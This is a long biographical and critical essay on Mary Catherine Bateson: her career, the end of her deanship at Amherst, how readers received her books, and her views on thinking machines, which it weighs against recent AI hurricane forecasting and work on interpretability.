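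She knew that a life can change so much that a person can't connect the earlier part with the later. For her research group in Iran, she wanted members who could both remember and analyse their childhoods. Men found this rewarding. But the women scholars she met had only blurred memories of being brought up for traditional roles, and the traditional women who remembered vividly couldn't step back and compare. She thought the scholars had coped with the change in their lives by forgetting.

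### Losing the deanship at Amherst

The book grew partly out of an interruption of her own. As dean of the faculty at Amherst College, Bateson enjoyed working out how the buildings, money, people and ideas of a whole institution function together. She noticed that departments competed without seeing how much they depended on each other. But the college had only recently begun to admit women as students. By her account, department after department "had chewed up and spit out the women" it hired to teach. She said she was caught between senior professors who didn't want women in authority and women who expected her to fix everything overnight.

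The college's president, Julian Gibbs, died suddenly while skiing on February 20, 1983, according to the archival directory SNAC. Bateson told Edge that a few senior people, acting as advisers, then staged "a coup". She was in shock and trying to keep the college running, and her position became untenable. At first she blamed herself, but after a long time trying to find out what had happened, she decided others had used the moment to pursue their ambitions.

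A former student who served on the committee that chose the next president remembered the period differently in the Daily Hampshire Gazette. G. Armour Craig, a professor and Amherst graduate, became acting president months before the trustees made their choice, and the writer called the transition "seamless". The writer was describing the presidency and may not have seen what happened to the dean. The writer also mistakenly describes Gibbs as a long-time member of the Amherst faculty, when he had taught at Brown University until he became president in 1979.

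A coup against the dean and a smooth change of president could both have happened. Neither account gives the side of the professors Bateson accused, so we have only her view of their motives. She also recognised how much the end of her deanship affected her memory of it. In her first year, a senior professor had told her husband that she was doing "amazingly well". She took the remark as friendly, but later found it hard not to hear it as a warning.

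She spent the following year on leave finishing the memoir, taught at Amherst for a year, and then took a longer leave to write. "After Amherst I rediscovered myself as a writer," she said. George Mason University offered her a post and agreed to let her take one semester a year off without pay to work on her books.

### How readers received the book

Jane O'Reilly, a co-founder of *Ms.* magazine, wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in 1989 that *Composing a Life* "made me gnash my teeth and weep". She had marked her copy so hard that broken pencil points covered her desk. According to NextTribe, the book was not a blockbuster at first but became very influential, especially in women's studies, and Hillary Clinton and Jane Fonda admired it. In their death notice, *Dr. Mary Catherine Bateson* (2021), Bateson's family called it a *New York Times* bestseller but dated it to 1991, perhaps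 meaning a later edition.

Trade reviewers were less enthusiastic. The Publishers Weekly reviewer (1989) found the premise of *Composing a Life* intriguing but the telling "self-indulgent". The Kirkus reviewer (1989) complained of random anecdotes and said Bateson wrote most passionately about her grievance at not becoming acting president of Amherst. He or she also said Bateson hadn't shown that the choices of the women she wrote about were more creative than those of anyone else trying to survive.

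Bateson could easily answer that last point, because she said on the first page that everyone composes a life. But if everyone does it, readers need some way to tell when it is going well. She mostly offered standards from art, such as balance, coherence and fit, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to a marriage or a job.

Five accomplished women are also a narrow basis for conclusions about lives in general. Bateson picked friends who had done well, so her book can't show how many other people improvised just as skilfully and failed. Money and education also helped these women. Joan Erikson had a garage to build onto, and Bateson could take long leaves from a professorship. The homeless people Bassuk interviewed had to improvise with far less, and the comparison to a work of art fits their lives less well.

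The Marginalian's admiring essay *Composing a Life* (2016) takes the book to mean that poor and oppressed people can practise this art with equal dignity. Bateson did write that even factory workers have to craft their own lives, "whether graceful and assured or stunted and askew". That is a fair defence of people's dignity, but it doesn't make their circumstances easier. Her later writing about a wider range of people is a better answer to the charge of narrowness.

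### Learning from other cultures and generations

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Bateson turned from how people arrange their lives to how they learn. The title refers to what people notice at the edge of their attention while they are busy with something else. She had already asked in *Composing a Life* how creativity could flourish on distraction. In 1991 she told the *Los Angeles Times* that having to think about family as well as work gave women "a capacity for complexity" that men had not been encouraged to develop. She was more careful in 2006, telling Marxsen that women were no more adaptable or creative than men, only more aware of needing to improvise.

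*Peripheral Visions* argues that most learning happens outside school, through taking part, and continues throughout life, according to a review excerpted in Publishers Weekly's *Books by Mary Catherine Bateson and Complete Book Reviews*. Bateson was especially interested in learning from unfamiliar cultures. Someone who lives abroad first finds that people there see the world differently, and may in time learn to see it their way. The visitor can then realise that there is more than one way to see it, and start to think about thinking itself. Bateson had practised this as a child, when she moved between several households and had to follow the rules of each without objecting that things were different at home. At 16 she went to Israel with her mother, stayed for a year, and learned enough Hebrew to attend an ordinary high school.

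In *Full Circles, Overlapping Lives* (2000), Bateson suggested that most people, who never spend a year abroad, could learn much the same thing from their relatives. She and her daughter were both born in the United States, thirty years apart, but she thought of them as coming from different countries. She argued that since relatives can love each other without fully understanding each other, strangers should at least be able to be civil. This is a little hopeful, because relatives usually have stronger reasons than strangers to be patient with each other.

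The book came out of a class she taught at Spelman, where traditional undergraduates studied alongside a group of older women. The older women had grown up under legal segregation in the South, and the younger ones were born after the civil rights movement. The students had signed up for the class rather than being selected by Bateson. One of them, Marymal Dryden, had left a comfortable marriage when she had two small children, partly because a painting of a poor black sharecropper made her own life seem superficial. Bateson considered her decision to leave a creative act. She told Edge that Picasso's life story does little for ordinary people's creativity, and that they learn more from someone they can identify with. The class partly answered the objection to her earlier book, although everyone in it had at least been able to take a college course.

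### Active wisdom

In *Composing a Further Life* (2010), Bateson applied the idea of improvisation to ageing. She argued that longer, healthier lives had created a new stage before old age, rather than simply extending old age itself. She called this stage "Adulthood II" and placed it somewhere between 50 and 80, or even 90 for some people. Its particular strength, in her view, was "active wisdom", or "wisdom on the hoof", which combined a lifetime's experience with enough health and energy to use it. She thought few people in the past had this combination.

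She had explained the reasoning to Marxsen four years earlier. By her account, Germany introduced pensions for its civil servants around 1900, when life expectancy at birth in the United States was about 45 and few workers lived to collect a pension for long. Now most people live to 65 and many can expect another fifteen or twenty years, so she saw no reason to treat that age as a turning point. Her figure somewhat overstates the contrast, because childhood deaths lower life expectancy at birth. A worker who was 40 in 1900 could expect to live well past 45.

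Experience alone doesn't make someone wise in this sense. Bateson pointed out that when the world changes rapidly, what older people know may no longer apply, which makes it harder for them to keep their authority, so they have to keep learning. She told Tippett that "we've been living longer and thinking shorter," and she hoped that people who kept learning would take a longer view of problems such as climate change.

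For the book she interviewed six older people, including Jane Fonda and a retired boatyard worker from Maine. They span a wider social range than the people in *Composing a Life*, but money still matters. When Marxsen remarked that her retired friends could afford to volunteer because they were financially secure, Bateson replied that it should be easier for retired people to find paid work that fits their lives. She also said that older people needn't be preoccupied with themselves if they were energetic, in decent health "and not impoverished".

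## What she said about thinking machines and human judgment

Bateson's published remarks on artificial intelligence (AI) fill only a few pages. In January 2015 Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think, and Bateson (2015) answered with *Machines That Think*, a piece of about 400 words. She returned to the subject in parts of the 2018 Edge conversation.

Bateson had also written the foreword to Michelucci's (2013) *Handbook of Human Computation*, which has more than a thousand pages on arrangements in which people and computers solve problems together. In 2018 she recalled telling the handbook's organisers that she knew nothing about the subject. They answered that if she had no time for a chapter, she could write the preface. She became "quite cranky" and told them to find someone else, but they kept sending her things to read. So she looked up human computation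 on Google and found that she knew "some corners of the field". She sent in everything she knew to prove how little it was, and they published it. Given how she wrote it, the foreword should not be treated as a worked-out theory, but it did get her talking again with people who worked on AI.

All this came before chatbots built on large language models, and Bateson did not address much of what people now argue about. According to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a post by a research institute concerned with AI risk, the 2015 prompt mentioned "Superintelligence" and "existential risks", and nearly 200 people replied. Bateson did not discuss either topic in 2015 or 2018, nor did she discuss regulation or technical methods for making AI safe. She did ask whether anyone could program a computer to support "family values", or "any values at all", but did not pursue the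 question.

Some other contributors were more interested in the machines themselves. McCorduck (2015), in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, thought people had "developed a new mind". Nicholas Carr, who posted his answer on his blog Rough Type, thought much of AI's power came from its mindlessness, which he found reassuring. Levi (2015), in *Human Responsibility For Machines That Think*, hoped machines might take over enough thinking and work to bring people close to Marx's utopia. Bateson agreed with Carr that the machines lacked something, but she worried that their users would forget it.

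Her remarks add up to an argument, though she never set it out in this form:

1. Computers help when they do things people fully understand, and are risky in situations people don't fully understand.
2. Compassion, imagination and aesthetic judgment are mysterious even in people, so people can't expect them of computers.
3. People will let computers make decisions anyway.
4. A computer doesn't know what it doesn't know and can't ask what else it should find out, so it lacks humility.

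So people have to supply the qualities that machines lack. Bateson said in 2018 that people could still bring humor, imagination and humility to their dealings with their devices.

### Understanding and checking

Bateson wrote that it is "a great boon" when computers perform, faster and more accurately, operations that people fully understand, but not when people use them in situations they don't fully understand. She shifts here from operations to situations, and people can understand one without the other. For example, an accountant's software does sums that anyone can check, in an economy that nobody fully understands. Hurricane forecasters now have nearly the opposite problem, because they know a lot about the physics of storms but can't fully explain how their best program works.

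eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) explains that the older "dynamical" models solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on a supercomputer. An AI model instead learns patterns from past weather. The model in Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It needs only a grid of squares 28 km across, which its developers call 100 times coarser than the grids of traditional models, although forecasters had thought that predicting a storm's strength depended mainly on very fine-grained data. The developers say it "remains an open research question" how the model does so well with so little detail.

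The meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that the DeepMind model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the 2026 season up to September 6. It was better by as much as 30% five days ahead, and it had also been more accurate at most lead times the year before. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted that it would head toward southeastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

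Anyone who followed Bateson's rule strictly would have refused to use this model. Forecasters can rely on it because they can compare each storm's path with the prediction within days. They can also use this comparison to learn when to distrust a model. In 2025 the European Centre's AI model did well on storms' paths but was "absolutely atrocious" on their strength, in Lowry's words, and did worse than a simple estimate from past climate. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the previous year's storms. So far the correction covers only the single forecast, not the sets of many forecasts that professionals prefer.

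Understanding still has some value. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told eNCA that physics-based models provided the baseline on which developers trained the AI models. A model's good record on past storms is also a weaker guide to how it will perform on a storm unlike any of them, and an explanation of how the model works would help most in that case.

Much of what people ask of language models has no such check. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may never find out if the advice was good. It would help to know how the program arrived at it, but researchers are a long way from being able to say. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, used to focus on "fully understanding" their mechanisms. It now gives more attention to work that could help with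 safety within 18 months. Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind had reported a similar change there a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, so people learn less by reading what a model writes.

Bateson's first premise is therefore too strict as she wrote it, but a revised version holds up well, namely that computers are risky where people can neither follow what the program does nor find out soon enough whether it was right.

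### Compassion and imagination

Bateson's second premise assumes that people can't build what they don't understand. That was reasonable when a programmer had to write out every step. But the developers of a learning program specify how it should adjust itself, and it may then do things they can't explain, as the hurricane model does. People have always produced some things without being able to explain them, as parents do when they raise compassionate children without a theory of compassion.

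So a machine can produce work that seems to come from these capacities, even though they are mysterious. Whether the machine has them is a separate question, and it matters more for some capacities than for others. A program can write a kind letter to a widow, but if nobody who produced the letter cared about her, most people would hesitate to call it compassionate, even if it comforted her, because compassion involves caring. Programs that write such letters don't refute Bateson's claim about compassion, because she was talking about more than the wording.

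Imagination is harder to separate from its results. AI systems have recently proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. A mathematician who did that would get credit for imagination without anyone asking how the idea came. A program may only try a great many combinations until one works, but if imagination is as mysterious in people as Bateson said, nobody can be sure that mathematicians do something altogether different. It would have been consistent for her to say that people didn't know whether a machine could have imagination, but in 2018 she went further and said that AI "lacks imagination". That may have been fair about the programs of the time, but it is much harder to defend now.

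Aesthetic judgment is somewhere in between. A program could count the repeated sounds in an Arabic ode, as Bateson once did, and learn which lines readers tend to admire. Predicting what readers will admire is useful, but a person can do it without liking poetry.

### Leaving the decision to the machine

Bateson expected people to let machines make decisions because the machines seemed capable of it. "How tempting to leave the decision to the machine," she wrote. She had seen letters and student papers whose writers had accepted a spell-checker's corrections without looking at them, so that "mod" became "mad". Her own computer had changed her plan to "rendezvous" with someone in Santa Fe to "render vows".

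She then jumped from typing mistakes to drones that choose their own targets and have "an unfortunate tendency to attack wedding parties". This example is misleading, because crews flew the American drones that hit wedding parties in those years by remote control, and people chose the targets. A person who mistook a celebration on a screen for something sinister was judging badly from a distance, but had not handed the decision to a machine.

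Specialists at the National Hurricane Center haven't left the forecast to AI, even though a program is better than they are at part of the job. They compare several models, which according to Brown can "wildly flip" a storm's predicted path from one run to the next, and decide which ones to believe and how to blend them. Their work fits the broad definition of human computation that Michelucci (2013) gives in *Synthesis and Taxonomy of Human Computation*, which is people taking part in computational systems.

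The forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, show what the specialists add. The DeepMind model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted path swung back and forth before settling on a shift to the east. The official forecast moved east gradually, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought it had settled on the right path sooner. According to Local 10, the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because people can't make sensible decisions about evacuations if the forecast jumps every six hours.

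A storm forecast affects what people do, so the people who hear it are part of the system too. A score that measures only the distance between the predicted storm and the real one leaves out that effect. Bateson had made the general point in her keynote on Norbert Wiener in Technology and Society, where she said that someone who thinks in whole systems stops feeling like the owner of "a garden or a child, or even a computer" and begins to feel part of the system that includes it.

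The hurricane figures also raise a difficulty she didn't consider, that keeping a person in charge can make the result worse. For two seasons, the center's forecasts of storms' paths, after specialists had refined them, were on average less accurate than one program's raw output. Hannay (2015), in *Don't Just Think, Feel*, another answer to the Edge question, went much further and called human operators the most common source of "dysfunction, delay and disaster" in vehicles.

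Bateson's warning is strongest when a person has information the program lacks but doesn't check its output. A writer knows which word she meant, so she can catch a spell-checker's mistake by glancing at the page. A forecaster can't be as sure where a storm will go, and often does well to defer to the computer model. The Hurricane Center's practice shows only that trained people can keep checking when that is their job. It is little evidence that a tired student with a paper due in the morning will do the same.

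Medicine was her other example. She thought people could "surely" program machines to prescribe drugs, but that machines were unlikely to do better than people at doing no harm. She gave no reason, and the human standard isn't very high, since doctors sometimes prescribe the wrong drug. A trial could settle the matter for a particular program if it measured the right outcomes. In 2018 Bateson said that after asking whether a drug works, people should ask what else it does. The same question applies to an automatic prescriber, because patients might get the right pills but miss the conversation in which a doctor would have noticed another problem.

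### Humility

Bateson's last premise rests on a view of science she set out in *The Illusion of Certainty*, her answer when Edge asked in 2014 which scientific idea was ready for retirement (Bateson, 2014). She argued that scientific knowledge depends on being open to correction, and that the public mistakes this strength for a weakness. People hold on to ideas that scientists gave up long ago, such as the danger of swimming after lunch. She thought they see knowledge as "additive" and don't expect a new fact to change how the old ones fit together. When scientists revise a claim, people take it as a reason to doubt the rest, and she thought this encouraged climate change denial.

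In 2018 she said that machines lacked the same openness. She preferred the word "wisdom" to "intelligence" because it has more dimensions, and she called humility one of the most essential elements of wisdom. She said a computer will make projections even when nobody has given it all the relevant information. People supply it with data and procedures but no way of saying, "What else should I know before I look at this question?" She added that people find this hard too, taking a while to learn to solve a problem and longer to realise what they would have needed to know.

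Programs can now do some of what she found missing. DeepMind's hurricane model produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm. If 300 of them bring hurricane-force winds to a town, a forecaster can read that as a 30% chance. The model is well calibrated if such winds arrive about 30% of the time when it gives that figure, which people can check over many storms.

The large number of futures matters because a smaller set can easily miss rare outcomes. Suppose a storm has a 1 in 200 chance of strengthening very suddenly, and each run of the model independently has the same chance of showing this. The probability that at least one of *n* runs shows it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. That is about 22% with 50 runs, the number the system produced in 2025, and over 99% with 1,000.

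This humility is limited, because the spread of forecasts reflects what is uncertain given the data that went in and can't reveal that someone left out an important measurement. Brown made nearly the same complaint as Bateson when he said that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure, so the specialist has to do that.

Chatbots now have a way to find out what else they should know, since they can search the web or ask the user a question before they answer. Getting a program to do this when it should is harder, and depends partly on how people score its answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Guessing then has a higher expected score than leaving a blank, even with a 5% chance of being right. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, someone with a probability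 *p* of being right can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points, or 4*p* − 3, from answering. That is better than a blank only when *p* is above 75%. Some examiners deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing, and developers who want a program to admit ignorance can do the same.

Bateson asked, "How do we get there?" and answered, "I don't know." Scoring partly answers her question, but it discourages bluffing only on questions that somebody has thought to ask. Correcting forecasts has a similar limit. HCCA, one of the Hurricane Center's tools, is built to be open to correction. It combines the best models and corrects for their biases as it goes along, and it has predicted storms' strength especially well in 2026. But HCCA only adjusts how it uses the models it has. Meteorologists had to decide to add a new kind of model that few of them could explain, and that decision is closer to the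 rearranging of knowledge that Bateson had in mind.

She also spoke of building humility "into our interactions with our devices", which is easier than building it into the devices. A forecaster who knows that a model underestimates strong storms can use it safely even though its output includes no warning.

### Learning about thought from machines

Bateson saw a benefit in the effort to build thinking machines, which she thought was "certain to make us aware of aspects of thought" that people don't yet fully understand. She wrote that the design of computers had already brought a new awareness of redundancy in communication. A redundant message contains more than the minimum needed, so the receiver can recover it when part of it is lost, much as repeated sounds could help a reciter recover a forgotten line.

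She also expected that people who have to decide how far a machine should rely on statistics would become more aware of how much ethnic profiling goes into human judgments. She wondered how many more decisions would follow the logic of "everyone does it, it must be OK". Each person who acts on that reasoning gives the next one more evidence that everyone does it.

"Certain" was too strong, because a machine may do a task by a method quite unlike a person's, and then we learn little about human thought from its success. The hurricane model did show that experts were wrong to think they needed much finer data, but that was mostly a lesson about storms. Noticing a prejudice in a program's output may make it harder to deny, but doesn't make people give up their own prejudices.

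Bateson ended the essay by asking whether people would push humor, awe, kindness and grace aside because they are hard to program, or would come to value them in new ways. She also asked whether people would be better or worse off if wishful thinking disappeared, and perhaps hope with it.
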